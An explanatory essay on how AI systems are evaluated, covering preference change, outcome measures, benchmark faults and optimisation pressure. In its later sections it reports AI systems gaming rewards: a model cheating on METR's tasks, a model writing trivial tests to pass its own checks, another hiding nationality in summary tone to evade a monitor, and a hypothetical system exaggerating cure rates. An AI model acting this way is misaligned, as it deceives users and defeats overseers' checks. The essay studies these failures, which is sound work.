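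Researchers usually model an AI system's task with a set of situations, a set of actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states", which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), the score a person in state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from situation s to situation s′. The system's actions can also move the person from one cognitive state to another. To add up the rewards, somebody has to decide which state's reward function to use.

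In an invented example, Ines has an AI assistant that suggests things to do in the evening. For four weeks, it can either leave her habits alone or keep steering her towards an online forum about conspiracies. One week of steering is enough to change her outlook. Her earlier self gives 1 point to each week of being left alone and −2 to each week of steering. Her later self gives −1 to each week of being left alone and 3 to each week of steering.

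| Whose scores count | Leave alone | Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self's | 4 | −8 |
| Her later self's | −4 | 12 |
| Those of the self she is each week | 4 | 7 |
| Those of the self she is at the end | 4 | 12 |

Her earlier and later selves rank the two policies in opposite orders. If we count each week by her view at the time, steering scores −2 in the first week and 3 in each of the others, for a total of 7. It is already ahead after three weeks. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follow this rule, because people click according to what they want just then.

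Steering looks even better if Ines judges the four weeks once they are over. She gives them 4 points if the assistant leaves her alone and 12 if it steers her. A developer who trained the assistant on her final verdict would reward it for turning her into someone who approves. Hindsight removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead a shopper about a television, but it doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to steer Ines, because she is not wrong about what happened.

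A system that plans only a week ahead would not steer Ines, because steering her loses points in the first week. But Carroll and colleagues show that a system with a short horizon would also have no reason to avoid clickbait, which brings immediate reward and erodes the user's trust later.

A different story could produce the same numbers in the table and lead many people to side with Ines's later self instead of her earlier one. Suppose the assistant steers her towards a choir. She is shy and dreads the first week, then comes to love it and regrets her quiet evenings. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of such a case may not settle which self to trust. Even adding up the weekly scores assumes that a point means the same to both selves.

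In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul examines a similar problem in ordinary life. She discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learnt otherwise and also change what matters to her. Paul's best-known real example is having a first child. A woman cannot reliably decide whether to have one by imagining how she would feel, because she doesn't know what it will be like and she may come to care about different things. She could consult surveys of parents, but Paul objects that she would then be setting aside her own point of view on a deeply personal choice. Paul suggests that she might ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. That gives her a way to choose, but it does not tell an evaluator whether the choice turned out well.

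Technologies can also alter the standards of a whole society. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call this technomoral change. The contraceptive pill is a common example. It separated sex from reproduction, which helped change many people's moral views of sex outside marriage. If we judge the pill by today's sexual morality, we are using a standard that the pill helped create.

Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek looked for such a change while it was happening. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), they examined online discussions of Google Glass, smart glasses with a camera that Google introduced in 2013. Google had promised wearers control over their own data. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* explains that this idea of privacy was little use to the people around them, who couldn't tell whether a wearer in a cinema or a gym locker room was filming. People began to work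 out new ideas of what privacy required.

*An absurdist ethics of AI* takes a dilemma that Kudina and Verbeek describe and applies it to AI. When designers build a technology around certain values, they do not yet know its social effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology may have changed the values that people use to assess them.

However, the people who worried about Google Glass developed standards that counted against the device. A technology that changes people's standards does not always gain their approval, and the change can be an improvement. The risk that a system will make people easier to please is greater when developers train it on approval, because training then favours whichever changes in people raise the score.

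### Consent, double approval and unexposed judges

A developer could ask people beforehand whether they accept a system's influence. This would protect Ines from the forum but also keep her out of the choir, because she rejects both beforehand. Kahneman and colleagues raise the same difficulty in medicine. Few patients would agree to extra pain at the end of a procedure just to improve their memory of it, yet patients who had tried both versions would probably choose the longer one. They say there may be no straightforward answer to which preference should count.

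Consent can also bind a person to a goal she no longer has. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks for help ordering some. If the assistant always follows the earlier instruction, she can never reverse it. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will keep him writing even though it makes him miserable.

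Requiring approval both before and after would avoid relying on one self. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version, in which a policy is acceptable only if every self the person could become finds it at least as good as having no system. Steering Ines fails because her earlier self scores it −8 and scores leaving her alone 4. But suppose the assistant mentions the choir once and then drops the subject, which her earlier self scores 5 and her later self scores −1. They score leaving her alone 4 and −4, so both prefer the single mention, and it passes.

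The rule gives every possible self a veto, so it often permits only inaction, even when her later self would call that a waste of four weeks. It also requires the developer to predict the verdicts of selves who may never exist. A simpler version would be to ask the actual person twice, but she could be wrong both times. A man might agree to try an investment app and remain pleased with his 3% return because nobody tells him that a savings account paid 5%. Some of the users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted would at least have caught the problem when asked again.

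Developers could instead ask people who have not used the system. If they randomly gave the assistant to 100 people and withheld it from another 100, they might find that 70 users and 20 non-users approved of the forum. The difference of 50 percentage points would estimate how much the assistant had changed people's views. Carroll and colleagues consider a related rule, which scores a system by the preferences people would have had without it. Those preferences can develop over time, so the rule does not permanently tie people to their first opinions.

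But this kind of comparison measures only the size of the change and can't show whether it was for the better. The developers might get the same 70 and 20 for the choir. People who have not used a system may also have poor judgement, perhaps because of advertising or low expectations, and deferring to them gives up the chance that the system could improve their judgement. If almost everyone uses AI assistants, people who have not used one will be hard to find.

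Unexposed judges are free of the system's influence because they have no experience of it. Mill, by contrast, required competent judges to have experienced both of the pleasures they compared. Someone who has never sung in a choir is poorly placed to say what Ines has gained from it. But a month on the forum may leave a judge unable to assess it fairly.

Facts can sometimes settle such a disagreement. If the forum's conspiracies are invented, Ines's later self values the forum for false reasons, and an evaluator can discount her approval without deciding which self has more authority. Facts don't settle the disagreement about the choir. Even if her earlier self is right that the quiet evenings were peaceful and her later self is right that the singing is a joy, they would still disagree about how she should spend her time.

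## How are a system's consequences measured, and who chooses the measure?

An evaluator who can't decide whether to trust Ines's earlier or later verdict on the assistant might instead measure how it affected her life, such as how well she sleeps or how often she sees friends. The evaluator would still have to decide what to compare Ines's life with, how long to wait, whether to count the effects on other people, and which results matter. Evaluators who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same system, even if they all measure carefully.

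### Estimating an effect

To estimate what would have happened without the system, evaluators use results from other people, or from the same person at another time. Random assignment gives them a good comparison group only if people accept their assignments, and METR lost part of its comparison group because some developers would not work without AI.

An evaluator who can't assign people at random can compare how two groups changed. Suppose programmers who adopt an AI tool go from 10 finished tasks a week to 16, while similar programmers who don't adopt it go from 10 to 13. The first group gained 6 tasks, but the second gained 3 without the tool, so the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 tasks a week. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If people adopted it because they were about to start a busy project, some of those 3 extra tasks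 are due to the project.

The evaluator also has to choose a time horizon. A tool may look better in its first week than after six months because people are excited to try it, or worse because they are still learning to use it. Skills that people stop practising may take years to fade, so a short evaluation could miss the loss.

Finally, the evaluator has to choose a unit, the thing whose results she measures. If an AI system helps people write job applications, she could measure the quality of the letters it writes, whether an applicant later writes better letters without it, or whether the applicant and the AI together write a better letter than either would alone.

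Effects on society as a whole are the hardest to measure. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and the evaluator gives AI to a random half of them. If 8 of the jobs go to people with AI and 2 to people without, the trial shows a large benefit. But if she gave AI to all 100, there would still be only 10 jobs. The trial measures the advantage of having AI when others don't, not what happens when everyone has it. She would need to compare whole towns or industries to learn that, and even then, people in one town may compete for jobs in the next.

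### Three proposals

Developers usually test AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a way of scoring the answers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reviewed 28 cases in fields such as education, medicine and software, and found that systems with good scores often failed to help people in practice. One widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's checks, but in use it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

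Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility instead, which they define as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because she used the system:

U = C_after − C_before

Here C is a list of measures of the user's ability, such as the quality of her decisions or how much she remembers. C_before can be her ability before she first used the system, to show lasting change, or her ability without it at the same point in time, to show how much it helps her in the moment.

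The first option, comparing results before and after using AI, can mislead if the evaluator uses it alone. If a pupil's score rises from 50 to 65 over a year with an AI tutor, the tutor's measured utility is 15, even if she would have reached 62 without it. Mondal and Bhardwaj also recommend comparing people who work with and without AI, which would correct this error.

They want evaluators to report results separately for each group and goal, because an average can hide harm. In their invented example, a company is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports that the assistant solves 89% of test problems and that engineers finish tickets 32% faster with it. A fuller evaluation gives utilities of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. A company with mostly senior staff could average these figures by headcount and not notice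 that its juniors were getting worse.

In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues object that researchers tend to test whether an AI system working alone can beat a person working alone, which encourages developers to build replacements for people. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much people achieve with AI. They suggest a trial on real software problems that compares people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who exchange work with it in stages. The researchers would record the quality of the work and the time taken, and test people's unassisted skill before and after. Kulveit and colleagues accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, also need testing alone.

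How well a team of a person and an AI system appears to do depends on what the evaluator compares it with. If the person scores 50 alone, the AI scores 80 alone and the two together score 78, the team does 28 points better than the person but 2 points worse than the AI. An employer who cares only about the score would use the AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues' case for keeping the person therefore relies on other consequences, such as people's wages, skills and influence over what happens.

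In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, look furthest ahead. They use "alignment myopia" for the habit of training AI on immediate preferences while neglecting later effects. They review research on four facets of well-being:

- cognitive capacity, such as learning and critical thinking;
- relationships and belonging;
- emotional states;
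- identity and agency, including a sense of purpose.

Each case contrasts an immediate benefit with a possible long-term harm. In one cited year-long study, cancer specialists became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise.

| Proposal | Unit | Good result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondal and Bhardwaj | Each user, by group and goal | Greater ability to reach the goal | The user earlier, or without the system |
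| Kulveit and colleagues | A person working with AI | Better joint work, with gains in skill and well-judged trust | The person alone and the AI alone |
| Denton and colleagues | The user and society, over months or years | Lasting well-being in four areas | None specified |

A translator might do better work with AI, become worse at translating alone, and stop feeling that the translations are her own. The three proposals would have an evaluator look at different effects first, though each allows for some of the others. Denton and colleagues' approach covers the most but is the hardest to carry out. As they acknowledge, AI is only one of many influences on a person's life over several years, so a change in her well-being is hard to trace to a particular behaviour of the model.

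### From lines of code to apps in use

Software shows how much the choice of outcome matters, because researchers can count the work at several stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

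| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

AI therefore raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180%, but raised releases by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, rather than assigning the tools at random. They avoided comparisons within the same year because developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. But anything else that changed between the two years could look like an effect of AI. To check for this, they applied the method to two products without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits for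 one and a 23% increase for the other, which might really help developers. That increase is well below the 109% they found for agents that work alongside the developer.

They explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do at each stage. Someone must review the code, fit it into the project and decide when it is ready. In their model, if the amount of code grows by a factor of A, and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

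(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. The formula predicts that this would produce 55% more files, and the measured increase was 51%. The researchers chose the two constants to fit these data, so the close match doesn't independently confirm the model. As A grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the result approaches 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59, so even unlimited code would yield only 59% more files unless AI also helped with the later work.

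Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But in the three stores with usage data, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves. And a dosage calculator that one clinic relies on every day would hardly show up in download figures.

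The size of a measured effect also depends on how researchers average their results. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their gains are 100% and 10%, an average of 55%. But their combined output rises from 101 to 112, or about 11%. The 55% describes the typical developer's experience, while the 11% is closer to what an employer of both would want to know. Estimates with other samples and measures can be far lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covered 160,097 developers, estimated that AI increased quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

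A company selling a coding tool has an obvious reason to advertise the number of commits made with it. Even if that number is accurate, a customer can learn very little from it about whether she will get better software.

### A test that rejects correct work

A measure of results can also be wrong about what it is supposed to check. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare AI models. For each problem, the model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, which it must repair. A computer then runs hidden tests on the repair, so the code can pass without a person's approval.

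*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the problem description, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

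About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A programmer who solved every problem except these would score about 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%. Further gains might therefore be poor evidence of greater skill. The models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training, so a model could pass by remembering the expected name. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

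The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest. This selection also made the audit better at finding tests that reject correct work than at finding tests that accept bad work. OpenAI found both kinds in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, where some tests check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation.

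OpenAI needed human judgement to find these faults, even though the measure was meant to make such judgement unnecessary. Engineers read the problems and decided what a reasonable programmer would understand by them. They judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 in the company's other review, in which AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision.

### When the sign improves and patients die

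Medical researchers often use a proxy called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, because it changes sooner than an outcome such as death. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that come too early. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping properly. Doctors therefore had a plausible reason to think drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

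Starting in 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. All the patients had at least six early heartbeats an hour. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Their risk of dying from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the treatment was supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high. Yet the drugs had suppressed the early beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A second trial, with another drug of the same kind, also ended early because more patients were dying.

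A doctor who checked only the heart tracings would have thought his patients were improving. The early beats were a sign of danger, but the drugs could also cause fatal rhythms, and counting early beats did not capture that risk. Even if patients with a better reading usually live longer, a surrogate measure is reliable for a particular treatment only if it reflects every important effect the treatment has on the outcome.

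Philosophers of medicine often cite this case to show that doctors should trust statistics over reasoning about how the body works. One of them, Holman, disputes that lesson and sees the case as massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests distorted the research. If he is right, the case is also a reason to ask who chose a measure and what they stood to gain from it.

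Evaluators of AI use surrogate measures too. Denton and colleagues describe how companies that recommend videos and posts moved from counting clicks to counting how many users stayed for the long term. The new measure covers a longer period, but people also keep returning to things they are addicted to. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a health-care system that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their need for it, and enrolled too few Black patients.

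CAST could measure deaths directly, and almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Evaluators of AI often have no single outcome that shows as clearly whether a system is good, so they have to combine several.

### Weighing assisted and unassisted work

Suppose a hospital tries out an AI tool that helps nurses calculate drug doses. On a 100-point test, it raises their scores by 15 points when they have it and lowers them by 5 when they don't, because they get less practice. If u is the share of the work they do without the tool, the average change is

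15 × (1 − u) − 5 × u = 15 − 20u

This is positive only if u is below 0.75. The tool therefore helps on balance if nurses do less than 75% of the work without it.

| Share of work without the tool | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 0% | +15 |
| 50% | +5 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 90% | −3 |

The hospital can measure u by keeping records, but records can't show whether a point lost without the tool matters exactly as much as a point gained with it, as the formula assumes. Nurses may have to work without the tool mainly in emergencies or when the computers fail, when mistakes may do more harm. If the hospital counts each point lost without the tool three times, the balance becomes 15 × (1 − u) − 15 × u, and the tool helps only if u is below 50%.

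An evaluator who averages the two results, +15 and −5, gets +5. This gives both kinds of score equal weight, even if she thinks she has avoided choosing weights. Equal weights match the first calculation only if nurses do half their work without the tool.

Counting how many patients each kind of mistake injures would improve the hospital's calculation, but it wouldn't make the choice of weights purely a matter of fact. The hospital would still have to decide how a serious injury compares with several minor ones, and how either compares with the hours that nurses save. It might also value nurses' skill for its own sake, or because a nurse who leaves for a hospital without the tool will need it. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow evaluators to combine results with weights that depend on the person and setting, but they prefer to report each result separately because a single total can hide harm to one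 group.

### Values inside a measure

Values affect the choice of weights, and the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that they are also part of what scientists mean by well-being. She calls a statement such as "AI companions reduce well-being" a mixed claim, because it reports a cause and effect but one of its terms depends on a value judgement. To test the statement, a researcher must first decide what counts as well-being. A researcher who uses a mood questionnaire might find that companions help, while one who counts close friendships might find that they do harm. Experiments cannot determine which measure captures a good life, and a researcher may choose one without noticing that she has made a value judgement.

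She could drop the word and report only that companions raise mood by half a point and reduce time with friends by an hour a week, leaving readers to decide what these changes are worth. People with different values could then check each finding as a matter of fact. This is good practice, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still chose to record mood and time with friends rather than, say, honesty or religious life, and readers can't weigh an effect that nobody measured.

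Alexandrova recommends that scientists who study well-being disclose the value judgements in their measures, check whether those judgements are controversial, and consult the people concerned. She does not conclude that such research is hopelessly subjective. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the charge of subjectivity in a similar way. They want evaluators to publish their choice of people, goals and measures before collecting data, and argue that benchmark designers make the same choices without stating them.

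A measure can also contain a value judgement without being arbitrary. The researchers who counted deaths in CAST assumed that it is bad for patients to die. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, and it didn't affect which group had more deaths.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

Even an evaluator with an uncontroversial measure has to stop measuring at some point. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a serious problem for consequentialists, because most of an act's consequences come later and are unknowable. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts can also have effects on this scale, since a small change in someone's day can alter when she conceives, and therefore which child and which later descendants are born. The consequences we can see are a tiny part of the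 total, so Lenman doubts that they are much evidence of whether an act is best overall.

The usual reply is that we should judge by expected consequences, and that the unknown ones cancel out. Suppose tutor B raises a pupil's mark by 7 points, and choosing it also changes the distant future by either +1,000 or −1,000 points. If both are equally likely, the expected change is 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0, so the 7 points still make B the better choice. Lenman objects that having no idea which is more likely is different from knowing that they are equally likely.

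The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends the reply for cases like the bandit's, where for every story in which mercy leads to disaster there is an equally plausible one in which cruelty does. But she thinks it fails when we have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and can't tell how they balance. AI may often be like this. Denton and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that if people get answers on demand, they will learn less and add less to shared knowledge. But AI might also help scientists make discoveries much faster. We can't assume that these effects cancel out, and we would learn little about either from a year-long trial of a tutor.

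An evaluator can still say that B's pupils scored 7 points more by the summer without making the broader claim Lenman attacks, that B makes the whole future better. The score may be all a parent choosing a tutor needs to know, but a government deciding whether to give every child a tutor for the next twenty years would need to know more than the exam results.

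## What goes wrong when a system is optimised for measured results?

A government that chooses AI tutors by their pupils' exam results gives developers a reason to train tutors to raise those results. Some researchers would welcome this. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) urge developers to "optimize for outcomes, not approval". They would judge a business plan by whether it produces a working business, and medical advice by whether it makes the patient healthier.

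People who favour optimising for measured results argue mainly that training on approval teaches systems to flatter people, and flattery doesn't change results. For example, praising a café owner's plan won't bring in the money he needs for rent.

Kazeev and Phan don't want developers to pursue results at any price. They propose a floor of four requirements that would hold whatever users or cultures prefer:

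- competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, as judged by results that evaluators have named in advance;
- factual accuracy, which evaluators can check by scoring the system's forecasts;
- honesty, which rules out saying what the system itself represents as false, leaving things out strategically, or distorting its confidence to win approval;
- lawfulness, which rules out fabricating evidence, arranging bribes and otherwise helping users escape rules that bind everyone else.

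Competence is the objective, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on it. The system looks for the best result it can get within those constraints, and refuses if it can't meet them. People's preferences still count once the constraints are met. For example, a system can adapt its advice about ageing parents to a family's customs, but it can't help someone buy a government job, even where people think that is normal. Critics question who has the authority to set such constraints for everyone.

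Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal, not the floor, determines which results to measure. They consider the choice of goal a legitimate matter of values when people disagree about it, for example over whether schooling should raise earnings or independence.

Results can be slow to arrive. Kazeev and Phan admit that results are often scarce and that systems may game the measures. But they think gaming is a smaller risk when a system is optimised for results rather than approval, because the only gap it can exploit is the one between a result and its measurement. They suggest narrowing this gap with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best average score for reporting what she believes.

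Under one such rule, her penalty is the square of her error. If a treatment cures 60% of the people who complete it and she forecasts 0.6 for each of them, her average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she forecasts 0.9 for each instead, it rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Even a narrow gap matters if training keeps pushing a system towards it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, lists four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished:

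- Regressional: a high score is partly luck, so anyone who picks the highest score also picks luck. If a school tests 20 equally good tutors, and chance shifts their average marks with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top tutor will typically look nearly 6 points better than it is.
- Extremal: a link that holds in the normal range breaks down at the extremes. An hour of past papers a week may help pupils understand mathematics, but twenty hours would leave no time to learn anything new.
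- Causal: changing the measure does not change the thing it used to accompany, as when drugs suppressed early heartbeats without saving patients.
- Adversarial: someone with a different aim exploits the measure. A company might find out which topics an exam covers and have its tutor teach nothing else.

The harm may not show at first. Heath cites work by Gao and colleagues, who trained systems on an imperfect reward and checked them against a better standard. As training continued, performance by the better standard rose and then fell. A developer who checked only early in training would have seen improvement on both measures.

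Reward hacking is when a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted the measure to capture. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want "if they understood". By this definition, no one can ever identify reward hacking from a score alone, because someone has to work out what a designer who understood the system's behaviour would think of it, which is a form of idealised judgement.

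### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which would take a person a day.

The model cheated in many of its attempts, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

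| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same work by the model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts with cheating was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

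METR's usual rule fixes how to score cheating before anyone sees the results, much as Kazeev and Phan would want. But somebody still has to decide which attempts the rule covers. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test, or uses methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem within the expected limits. People can disagree about those limits. For example, opening a textbook is cheating in an exam but may be what the teacher wants in a project. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

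METR based its view of the model's abilities partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing ones at software and research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The rate of cheating is also a measure that developers could target. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. But METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learnt to avoid detection.

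### When a lie improves the result

Training on results can go wrong even if everyone agrees on the measure and nobody tampers with it. For example, an AI system might advise patients about a treatment that cures 60% of those who complete it. Half the patients might complete it if the system describes it honestly, and 80% if the system exaggerates the chance of a cure.

| Out of 100 patients | Honest advice | Exaggerated advice |
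|---|---|---|
| Complete the treatment | 50 | 80 |
| Cured | 30 | 48 |
| Complete it without being cured | 20 | 32 |

A developer who grades the system by the number of cures will reward the lie, because it really does produce 18 more. Some patients might be grateful if they found out about the lie, but the 12 extra people who went through the treatment without being cured probably wouldn't be.

Kazeev and Phan warn that their own proposal can reward deception. People often do better with an inflated view of their prospects, so a system trained on results will learn that it can help people by deceiving them. Such a system is paternalistic because it bypasses people's judgement for their own good. Kazeev and Phan see it as the mirror image of a flattering chatbot, which deceives people to win their approval.

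They therefore make honesty a constraint instead of one more thing to score. If the developer deducted 10 points for exaggerating, the lie would still score 48 − 10 = 38, against 30 for telling the truth. A deduction of more than 18 points would be enough in this case, but a more effective lie would need a larger one. A constraint rules out the lie however many people it would cure. The system could still choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does. For example, it might begin by truthfully telling patients that most people who finish the treatment are cured.

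Kazeev and Phan do not expect perfect honesty in practice, because customers would abandon an assistant that lectured them for wanting a sales pitch. They would let it write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They want developers to enforce honesty more strictly as institutions allow it.

A consequentialist could object that the developer stopped counting too soon. Suppose patients hear that the system exaggerates, and from then on only 40% of patients complete the treatment. The treatment then cures 24 in every 100, which is 6 fewer than with honest advice. This loss cancels out the 18 extra cures after another 300 patients and keeps growing after that. Patients may also stop believing the system about other treatments. On this view, honesty needs no special status, because lying has worse consequences.

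This reply works only if patients find out about the lie. If they never do, or if the trial ends after the first 100 patients, lying still produces better results. A consequentialist can still support a strict rule against lying if she doubts that anyone can measure lost trust well enough to include it in training, or that a system can tell which lies will stay secret. She and Kazeev and Phan would then build the same system for different reasons. They would disagree only about a lie that was certain to help and certain never to be discovered, and no developer is likely to know that a lie meets both conditions.

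### Rewarding the steps

A developer who wants to enforce a constraint has to look at how the system reaches its results. In process supervision, she rewards the system for each step of its work, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes. He gets the correct answer, 1/4, and a teacher who marked only answers would give him full marks. The same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, when the right answer is 9/16. A teacher who marked his working would have caught the mistake the first time.

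Kazeev and Phan recommend supplementing measured results with process supervision. It works best for formal mathematical proofs, because a computer can check every line. In other fields, an evaluator could ask whether the system gathered the right facts and changed its mind when the evidence changed.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that checking a system's steps is not enough if the system also learns from what happens later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system chooses each step to maximise the reward for that step plus the rewards it expects afterwards. A slightly worse step can therefore increase the total reward if it makes a later reward easier to get.

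A system might write tests for a program, which a reviewer scores, and then write the program, earning a second reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Say the reviewer gives thorough tests 0.8 and easy tests 0.6, and the program would pass 70% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. The total reward is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 with the thorough tests and 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 with the easy ones, so training favours the easy tests even though the reviewer preferred the thorough ones.

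Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means that training adjusts each step using only the reward for that step, so success later on can't make up for a poor step now. The system would choose the thorough tests because 0.8 beats 0.6, then write the best program it could. To stop it from being short-sighted, an overseer adds approval for steps that she expects to be useful later. Each step's reward is then

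r + a

where r is the immediate reward and a is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves what can happen next. The system can still learn long plans, but they have to make sense to her.

This safety argument for human judgement doesn't assume that judgement makes an outcome good. The overseer is predicting consequences and may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues still trust her prediction because they expect future systems to find high-scoring plans that nobody understands well enough to recognise as harmful.

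### What MONA did in experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests and then a program, much as in the example above. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct but not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learnt to write trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, even though it received the same feedback on each step.

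In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

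With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learnt to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

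The experiment is good evidence that training on results can produce concealment, but weaker evidence that monitoring makes it worse. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid game. The system should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. The system can block the camera with a box, which lets it push in two boxes and collect two rewards. Heath, an independent researcher, reports results from the data DeepMind released and adds a small experiment. DeepMind's MONA runs used an ideal overseer, calculated from perfect play. Heath replaced it with one that learned from examples which moves to approve.

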